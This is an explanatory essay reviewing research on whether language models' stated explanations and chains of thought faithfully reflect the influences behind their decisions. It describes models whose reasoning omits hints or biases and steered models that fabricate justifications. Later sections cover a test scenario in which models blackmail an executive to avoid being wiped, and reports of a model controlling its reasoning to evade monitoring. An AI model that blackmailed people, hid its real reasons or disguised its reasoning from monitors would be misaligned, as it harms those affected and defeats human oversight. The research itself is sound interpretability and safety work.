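Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, using shared ideas about what usually causes what. Their best evidence came from a study in which participants assessed a job applicant and then estimated how much various details, such as her having spilled coffee, had affected their opinion of her. Except when participants were judging her intelligence, their estimates bore little relation to the details' real effects, but closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the application.

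The shoppers in the stockings experiment may have been right about their motivating reason. Perhaps the last pair seemed finer to them because of its position, and they chose it because it seemed finer. They would then have been unaware only of the position's effect.

The explanations people gave in the choice-blindness experiments of Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues are harder to defend. In the first study, published in 2005, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in 3 of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of these swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features, such as earrings,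 that only the rejected woman had. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those they gave for their real choices.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions, sometimes getting them wrong as a result, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

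### Comparing the named attribute with the choices

A model might leave out an influence like that because it is embarrassing. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied choices in which none of the important factors was embarrassing. They offered models two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, and asked which would better serve a goal such as patients' health over five years. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients take them). Neither option was better on every attribute. The model had to give its choice and then the single most important attribute for that choice, in a fixed form such as "A. Safety".

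Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning setting. On each subject, every model answered 400 problems, repeated with the options and attributes in different orders. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two options, to each model's answers:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ_f *β*_f *d*_f

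Here *p* is the probability that the model chooses option A, and *d*_f is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute *f*, which is negative if A is worse. The weight *β*_f measures how strongly each level of that attribute affects the model's choice, and *β*₀ allows for a general leaning towards option A. In the invented example below, *β*₀ is zero.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
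|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Safety | High | Low | +2 | 1.2 | +2.4 |
| Durability | Low | High | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Adherence | Medium | High | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.8, which gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of drug A, or a probability of 86 per cent. Safety contributes the most, so Freedman and Toni would call it the driver of the choice. If the model answered "A. Efficacy", its stated reason would not match the driver.

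The formula correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on problems that the researchers had not used to fit it. A simpler rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2 per cent. The models' choices therefore follow a pattern in which different attributes have different weights. But the attribute that the model named matched the driver in only 61.0 per cent of answers. This figure ranged from 37 per cent for GPT-5-nano when it chose software without reasoning to 85 per cent for GPT-5-mini when it reasoned about policies.

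As a control, Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of their packaging or the thickness of the border on their labels. The models named these attributes in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of answers, so they were not naming attributes at random. But according to the formula, these attributes drove the choice in under 2 per cent of cases. The models therefore had hardly any irrelevant influence to report, so the result doesn't show that they would admit to it.

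Freedman and Toni call the pattern "superficial belief". They borrow the idea from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that whether something believes a claim depends on stable patterns in its outward behaviour, not on what it is made of. The models behave as if they gave safety or efficacy a certain priority, at least in choices of this kind, but they can only partly state their priorities. The term is deliberately weak, and Freedman and Toni did not test whether the same priorities affect anything else the models do.

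### How reliable is the inferred driver?

Freedman and Toni inferred the driver from a formula that fails to predict about one choice in five, so a mismatch may be due to an error in the formula. Other formulas fitted to the same choices usually gave the same driver, but when two attributes contribute almost equally, calling one of them *the* driver is rather arbitrary. The named attribute differed from the driver 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, compared with 11 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

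The question about the "most important attribute" is also ambiguous. In the example above, efficacy has the largest weight, so "Efficacy" might be a correct answer about what the model weights most in general, even if a different attribute decided this choice. Freedman and Toni found signs of this confusion when they asked the models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each difference between the options was. In three of the eight combinations of model and setting, the models gave a positive score to nearly nine in ten attributes on which the two options were level, although such attributes cannot have decided the choice.

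The models gave these scores without being asked to choose an option. The scores identified the driver in 61.3 per cent of cases, about as often as the direct answers did. Naming an attribute while choosing was therefore no more informative than judging the attributes without choosing, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did no better than outsiders.

To check the formula, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the driver and separately removed each from the description of the options. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. The formula was therefore usually better than the model at identifying what mattered. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since the models' choices differed about a quarter of the time between reordered or repeated versions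 of the same problem. Even so, the named attribute may have had some influence in many of these cases without being what mattered most.

### Supplying what the model says is missing

People often explain a choice by saying what was wrong with the alternative. If a model says it declined a refund because the customer gave no proof of a hospital stay, we can add a doctor's letter and see whether the model changes its decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on questions about films and people.

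Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later, and had to choose its answer from six films. It picked *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original answer. The model behaved as though the missing date had been its reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall*, even though it had a much better reason, which was that the film was not one of the two in the question.

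Rastogi repeated this procedure with hundreds of questions and several models. In one part of the study, with three models and about 380 usable comparisons, the missing fact made the model choose the rejected option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7 cases. This gives an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. Both sentences had the same result in the remaining 350 or so cases, so differences were fairly rare despite the large ratio.

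A model that did not switch may still have given a faithful explanation. It may have had other reasons for its choice, or the new date may not have made the rejected option the better answer.

The rest of the study gives less support to the models' stated reasons. Rastogi designed it mainly to test whether adding the missing fact to a third option, which the model had not mentioned, would also make the model more likely to choose that option. In the same three models, the fact's effect was not significantly different from that of an irrelevant sentence after correction for the number of tests. With six options instead of four, the difference was significant, but only because of one model. Neither effect was clearly replicated in a second group of three models. The strongest result did not depend on the content of the reason. Models chose the option with the irrelevant sentence more often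 when it was the one they had rejected by name than when it was the third option. Perhaps the rejected option was already the model's second choice, and almost any change could lead the model to choose it.

Rastogi is an independent researcher who worked alone and used small open models. The sentences that supplied the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, which may explain part of the difference. In the third of cases where the two kinds of sentence were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00, which could be chance. The program that read the models' answers at first recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17 per cent of the responses that could be checked. Without correcting this and two smaller faults, Rastogi would have reported six significant results instead of four.

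About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. A false complaint cannot be a good reason for rejecting the option, but it may still be the model's motivating reason if the model misread the profile and rejected the option as a result. In the same way, Othello killed Desdemona because he wrongly believed she had been unfaithful.

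### Influences that explanations leave out

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) compared models' explanations with their choices in scenarios that looked more like real work. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to launch a system at once or inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. The scenarios varied the probability of a problem, its severity, the cost of inspecting and how the prompt described the evidence.

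The models nearly always explained their decisions as calculations of expected value, in which an agent multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability and adds the results. Suppose that every problem would cause a failure unless the model inspected first, and that a model that found a problem would cancel the launch and score zero. If the probability of a problem is *p* and inspecting takes *c* points off the score, inspecting is better by an average of 150*p* − *c* points. With a deduction of 30 points, a model maximising expected value should skip the inspection if the probability is 10 per cent, because inspecting would lose it 15 points on average. If the probability is 70 per cent, it should inspect, because it would gain 75 points on average.

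In practice, raising the probability from 10 to 70 per cent increased the rate of inspection by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect. For example, o3 inspected in 15 per cent of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89 per cent when it was severe. The calculation above exaggerates how much probability should matter, because a negligible problem would not normally make a launch fail. But Tafveez also reran cases where models had decided to skip inspection, changing only the probability, to 70 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher probability in at least 92 per cent of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases.

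This is evidence against explanations that present the probability as the deciding factor. An explanation that cites the probability as only one consideration could still be faithful, just as a clerk may truthfully say that a customer's illness counted in her favour and still refuse the refund.

Tafveez found the opposite mismatch by changing how the prompt described the evidence. The model could search diffuse background records in one version and look for a named safety report in the other. Switching from the records to the report changed 48 to 80 per cent of selected decisions, depending on the model, but only 20 to 68 per cent of the new explanations mentioned the report framing. By contrast, when Tafveez removed the cost of inspecting, nearly every explanation mentioned it.

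Tafveez had selected cases where the models were likely to change their minds, with only 25 per model for the change of description, so these figures show what can influence a decision but not how often it does. The two versions also worded the probability and severity differently, so the description of the evidence may not account for the whole effect. The comparison also sets a high standard, because an explanation of a decision need not cover everything that would have changed it. A person explaining their response to a safety report probably wouldn't think to add that they might have decided differently if the offer of records had been vaguer.

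### Explanations as predictions

Another way to judge an explanation is by how well it helps people predict what the model would do if the input were different. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. For example, if the model says it granted the refund because of the hospital stay, we can predict that it would be less likely to grant one to a customer who had simply forgotten the date. The standard doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so it can be used when that is unknown.

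In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers. The volunteers then predicted the model's answer to a modified version of each question, first without its explanation and later with it. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain small enough to be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations therefore raised confidence far more than accuracy. They helped more when two other language models made the predictions, especially the weaker one.

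The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the modified question, but sometimes they did harm. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took the comparison as a clue to what the model would say about police officers. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can mislead people when it does not determine the model's answer.

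A model can also show that it understands its own choice by finding a small change to the text that would reverse it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts, such as film reviews, and then edit each text as little as possible to change their own classification. The researchers gave the edited text back to the same model to see whether the classification changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

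This may show skill at the task more than self-knowledge. Anyone who can turn a favourable review into a hostile one will reverse the verdict of almost any competent reader, including themselves. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits then fell more often on the words that people had marked as important, but were no more reliable at reversing the models' own classifications. So an explanation can become more convincing to people without becoming more faithful.

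### Finding out what a model's explanation should have said

In most of these tests, the researchers decide in advance which influences to look for. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE that looks for influences nobody chose in advance. It takes many prompts, most of them from real users, and collects 30 responses to each from a model. A second model looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour and suggests possible causes. It then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

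One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a computer script that contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 produce whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the misleading names instead of following the arithmetic. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". It kept the story a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted".

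These are causes of the models' behaviour, and they may also have worked as reasons. The name `max` is normally good evidence about what an input does, and a hurried programmer might make Gemma's mistake by relying on it. The experiment cannot show whether Gemma treated the name as evidence or only followed a habit of pairing such names with ranges.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results to evaluate three interpretability tools, which try to describe in words what a network is computing. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of the tools to examine the network that had written the transcript. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of models from two other companies. The tools' descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that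 mattered and the behaviour it affected. But when the researchers checked one tool's descriptions for an explicit statement that one caused the other, they found it for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The researchers let the tools read the network's internal state but not alter it, because they thought altering it would come close to running the experiment itself. Tools that can alter it might do better. For now, someone who doubts a model's stated reason will learn more by editing the prompt than by using one of these three tools.

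### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can also supply training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer questions about their own transcripts, such as whether renaming the inputs would have changed their responses. Both models improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source. They also became better at judging whether a hint in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", had influenced their answer, although the training did not cover such hints. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak models predict the Qwen models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

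A model could learn to predict itself by learning general facts about how it behaves, as an observer would, or by drawing on information about its internal state that no observer has. Philosophers and AI researchers call the second possibility privileged access. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, using the same data. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. Even after training, the two Qwen models did not predict themselves clearly better than Opus 4.8 did from reading their transcripts.

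Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, reached a more favourable conclusion by a different method. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint from the question, and trained the model to report those changes. The training also changed some of the model's answers, despite a penalty the researchers added to limit this, so some of the reports it had been trained to give no longer described its own behaviour. When the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the trained model described its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent when the task was to say whether a first-person or third-person framing had affected its moral judgement of a story, and 63 per cent when it was to say whether a user's stated role had affected its refusal to help. Without the penalty, the trained model's reports matched the original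 model's behaviour better than its own.

Guo and colleagues then copied intermediate results from the network's processing of one question into its processing of another, and measured how this changed the model's answer and its report. The answer and the report usually shifted in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they had trained without the penalty. This suggests that the network used some of the same computation to produce both.

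The two studies can both be right. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used many kinds of edits, and only they compared self-prediction with prediction by another model trained on the same data. Guo's model may have simply learned to work out its answer to the question as if the hint were absent, much as people imagine a higher price to judge whether they would still have bought a coat. No observer can do this with the same network that makes the decision. But predicting a choice this way may be quite different from being aware of the considerations that settled it.

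### No access or selective reporting?

There are two main explanations for why models' stated reasons are so often incomplete or wrong. One is that the model has no access to what influenced its choice, so it writes whatever explanation usually fits such a choice. The other is that the network carries the relevant information, but training has made it favour explanations that people find acceptable. Developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and people would probably prefer "your hospital stay" to "the way you worded your request" as a reason.

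A language model's explanation could draw on some of what led to its decision. When a customer asks for a reason later in the same conversation, the network can use the intermediate results from its processing of the earlier text, including the original request. But because random draws made the difference between a refund and a refusal, the explanation could at best be that the hospital stay made a refund more likely.

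Freedman and Toni's results are hard to explain by selective reporting alone. Safety and efficacy are equally respectable reasons for choosing a drug, so a model would gain nothing by citing one instead of the other, yet the models often named the wrong one. Karvonen's models predicted their own behaviour no better than another model could, which also suggests that they lack access to what influences their choices, at least for the ordinary influences that CHIVE finds. Guo's results show that training can connect a model's reports to its choices, but not that the two were connected beforehand.

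Selective reporting fits some of the other evidence. The models in Tafveez's study used the respectable language of expected value whether they inspected or not, and never said they skipped an inspection to avoid learning about problems. However, a model with no access to its own reasons would produce the same pattern if it wrote the most plausible explanation. Tafveez's experiments on the cost of inspecting also suggest that avoiding such knowledge was generally not why the models skipped inspections, in which case they had nothing to conceal. In Turpin's experiment, the influence that the models left out was discreditable and hard to notice, so either selective reporting or a lack of access could explain the omission.

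To distinguish ignorance from selective reporting, we need an influence that an observer would easily spot but a model might be reluctant to admit. Suppose a customer-service model grants refunds to customers who threaten to post a bad review as often as to customers who have been in hospital. An experimenter could ask the model why it granted the refunds to customers who made threats, and ask a second model the same question about the same conversations. If the second model cited the threat and the customer-service model cited only goodwill, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation, since the threat was plain from the conversation. The experimenter could then tell the customer-service model that only an auditor would read its answer. If it now mentioned the threat, but did not mention threats in conversations where they had made no difference, that would be good evidence that it had been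 reporting selectively.

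## Is the decision made before the reasoning is written?

A model's chain of thought often reads like deliberation. In the refund case, the model might write that the customer missed the deadline, that she was in hospital at the time and that an exception seems fair, and then grant the refund. Because the model writes these sentences before it grants the refund, they could affect the choice, unlike a reason given afterwards. But they are evidence that the model weighed the illness against the deadline only if they helped to determine the result. If the network was going to grant the refund whatever it wrote, the decision was made before the reasoning was written.

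A decision that comes before the written reasoning could still be made for a reason. A driver who brakes for a child doesn't deliberate first, but the child is still her reason for braking. The network processes the whole request before it writes a word, and it might weigh the illness at that stage. An early decision would only mean we can't treat the written reasoning as the process of weighing the reasons.

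Researchers use linear probes, steering and resampling to find out when a model makes its decision. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights so that the total predicts something, such as whether the model will grant a refund. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards one option, which tests whether the pattern that a probe detects affects the model's choice. In resampling, researchers cut the chain of thought just before a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest many times, and compare the outcomes.

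### Predicting the choice before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to study whether a model would call a tool. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of available tools, such as a function that looks up the weather. The model could call a tool or do something else, such as ask for missing information. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two collections of prompts, When2Call and BFCL, and examined the activations just before each model wrote its first token of reasoning.

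A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.90 in the fourth. They became less accurate about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning but were nearly perfect by its end. The predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80 per cent of cases.

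This is less surprising than it sounds, because many of the prompts have a right answer. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the prompt can predict that a competent model will decline. A teacher can predict that a good pupil will say 391 when asked for 17 times 23, but the pupil still has to do the multiplication. To show that a probe detects a decision, a researcher should compare it with a program that sees only the words of the prompt. If the program predicts the choice equally well, the probe may be detecting only that the tool doesn't fit the request.

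A probe's accuracy is limited further when the choice varies between runs. All 100 runs of the refund request start from the same text, so a probe that reads the activations before the first word would have to make essentially the same prediction for the 70 runs that end in a refund as for the 30 that don't. At best, it could predict how often the model gives a refund. When the choice varies like this, the decision can't be complete before the model starts writing.

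### Pushing the choice the other way

A probe can predict a choice without detecting anything that causes it, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models. They averaged the activations from before the reasoning in cases where the model called a tool (*μ*₊) and in cases where it didn't (*μ*₋), and used the difference as the steering direction:

*v* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation and *h*′ is the altered one. A positive *α* pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative *α* pushes it away from doing so. The table shows the share of 100 cases in which the strongest steering reversed the choice of a model that reasoned before acting.

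| Model and prompts | Pushed away from the tool | Pushed towards the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 7 to 79 per cent.) As a control, the researchers steered along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. This reversed no choices, so not just any disturbance to the network produces the effect.

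The steered models often wrote justifications for their new choices. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling the tool, it reasoned that setting the volume must be correct and turned it up to 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered reasoning with the original, and agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied mainly on invented facts or intentions. People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly defended photographs they hadn't chosen.

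Pushing Qwen3-4B away from a tool had a different effect. On When2Call, the judges attributed 18 of the 27 switches they agreed on to long hedging. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, for example, the model hedged about whether it needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

This is good evidence that a model can produce reasons to suit a choice that something else has caused, but weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason. The steering direction came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers kept applying it while the model wrote, so it could influence every step. Qwen3-4B was also harder to steer when it answered without reasoning, with a highest reversal rate of 29 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when it reasoned. If the reasoning only defended a decision that the network had already made, leaving the reasoning out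 should have made little difference.

### When the preference settles

Researchers can also interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, reasoning before each move left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 of these decisions and recorded the probability of each move.

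The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning, slightly above the 0.25 expected from a blind guess, and 0.92 by the final quarter. Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable move stays the same. The most probable move changed six times on average before commitment, and the median commitment came 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. So in the maze, the model did not usually begin with a decision and spend the whole chain of thought defending it.

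The model wrote about half of its reasoning after its preference had settled. In 753 decisions it also stated its choice in the reasoning. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before the statement, typically by more than 500 tokens, so someone reading along would have thought the model was still undecided.

The researchers also questioned the model separately about the maze, for example about whether the door was open, to see what accompanied each change in its preferred move. Only 14 of the 682 changes came with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. The model therefore seldom changed course because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. It may still have had a reason, since someone can come to prefer another route by comparing two routes on a map they have read correctly all along.

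The "belief-action gap" of the title measures how well a move fits the information available. The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the expected value the model gave up by not making the best move according to those estimates. It fell from 0.467 before the reasoning to 0.268 after it, which suggests that reasoning helped the model act on the information it had. However, the inferred values were rough. They correctly predicted 29 per cent of new moves before the reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

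Preferences settled more abruptly in mathematics, logic and science problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence in turn and forced an answer. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to maths problems, one sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. The position of this sentence, called the commitment boundary, depended mainly on the model. It often came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through Gemma 4's reasoning and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's.

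Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often held a different answer with considerable confidence and then abandoned it. After the boundary, it frequently expressed doubts and rechecked its work, but this had almost no effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the process without influencing it. They tested this description by corrupting numbers in the model's reasoning on hard competition problems. With 20 per cent of the numbers corrupted, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95 per cent when they came after it. With half the numbers corrupted, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The later text clearly matters less, but "epiphenomenal" is a little too strong, because corrupting half the numbers in it still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

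They had also left out problems that the model could solve without any reasoning, where early decisions should be most common. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Reasoning Theater*, which compared easy and hard questions. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could often identify the eventual answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the start, well before another model could identify them from the text. On graduate-level science questions that required several steps, the answer emerged more gradually, and in DeepSeek-R1 it emerged in the text at about the same pace. The refund request fits neither group, because it takes no long deduction and has no correct answer to recall.

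### Which sentences make a difference

If part of the reasoning does settle the choice, we can ask which part. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to study a well-known test scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads its company's emails. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their reasoning contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The obvious explanation is that these models blackmail Kyle to preserve themselves.

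From each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. A model that loses a sentence often expresses the same idea a few lines later, so a single removal can make an important idea look unimportant. The researchers therefore kept removing the idea whenever it came back, and counted how many interventions it took before the idea stayed away. They call this number the sentence's resilience. They then compared the outcomes of runs in which the idea never returned with the outcomes when the original sentence was present, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

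*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* without the idea, and *q*ᵢ is its probability with the sentence in place. The measure is zero if the idea doesn't change the probabilities. A fall in the refund rate from 70 to 67 per cent would score about 0.002, and the fall from 70 to 20 per cent in the removal test would score about 0.53.

Sentences about self-preservation scored between about 0.001 and 0.003. They were also the least resilient, disappearing after one to four interventions. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about his affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail.

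They call this a null finding and do not claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part. Removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails in the prompt, including Kyle's plan to wipe the system at five. The network could respond to that threat without writing about it. To test whether the threat affects the model's decision, an experimenter would have to rewrite the emails so that nobody plans to shut the model down, as in the removal test. The planning sentences had a larger effect, but a sentence such as "I could email Kyle about the affair" is close to the decision itself and is not a consideration in favour of blackmail. Its effect therefore helps to show where the model decides, but not why.

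The effect of inserting a sentence depends on how the experimenter does it. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that raised doubts or ethical objections, and these usually had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail entirely. But when Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the second most probable move was correct, the model switched to it whenever its eventual move still had a probability below 0.7. Even at probabilities of 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. One likely explanation for the difference is that Okcu and colleagues made the model answer immediately, whereas the models in the blackmail scenario could carry on writing and drop a thought that didn't fit.

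Reasoning can also carry an influence it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. They selected chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning".

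They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. They changed only the applicant's name, from a stereotypically White man's name to a stereotypically Black woman's. On average, differences in what the model wrote about the applicant statistically accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision. In both experiments the reasoning seems to have helped settle the choice, but a reader would have learned nothing from it about the hint or the name. Showing that a chain of thought affects a decision therefore doesn't show that it names the considerations responsible.

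### Telling a leaning from a decision

People often lean towards an option before they deliberate. Someone with two job offers may favour one immediately, and a friend may correctly predict which she will accept. Her week of thinking may still have been real deliberation, because she might have discovered that the job she favoured required a two-hour commute and changed her mind.

The same can happen in a model. Boppana and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 answering a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. At first the probe predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model went through the options. At the 38th step the model's reasoning took into account the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A researcher who had stopped at 90 per cent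 would have reported that the model had decided, although it was about to change its answer for a good reason.

They also found that written changes of mind, such as backtracking, were about twice as common in responses where the probe was not confident throughout, so these expressions carry some information about the model's decision. But they did not reliably occur near the points where the probe's prediction shifted, so a sentence beginning "Wait" is a poor guide to exactly when a preference changes.

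A probe may also detect something researchers can't use to control the choice. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues could use activations from late in the interrupted reasoning to predict fairly well how decided the model was. Yet when they pushed those activations towards a particular move, the model made that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random push. Other edits might have worked better. But together with the successful steering of tool use, this result shows that researchers have to test separately whether a pattern predicts a choice and whether altering it changes the choice.

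Later considerations can overturn a leaning but not a decision. Suppose a probe puts the probability of a refund at 90 per cent once the model has read the customer's request. The model then starts to reason, looks up the customer's file, and finds that she left hospital three weeks before the deadline, which weakens her case. If the refund rate falls to about what it would have been had her message included that date, the probe had detected a leaning. If the model keeps granting refunds and finds some other excuse for them, it had decided before it looked at the file.

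The experimenter would also need a control in which the file contains only an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the box. A preference that any added text can change is no better a sign of deliberation than a fixed one. The model in the maze often abandoned its preferred move because of an unsupported claim that another was correct. This shows that the text influenced the choice, but not that the model was weighing reasons.

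### What developers reported in 2026

Developers read the chain of thought to catch models that misbehave, so they want to know whether they can trust it. They especially worry that a model might learn to tailor its reasoning to the people who check it. In March 2026, OpenAI published results on whether models can follow instructions about their own chains of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI considered this encouraging, because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to disguise it.

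OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less reassuring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra altered its reasoning as instructed in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, much shorter than those behind the March figure, so the results are not comparable.

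A model that can avoid a word on request will not necessarily conceal its reasons unprompted. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

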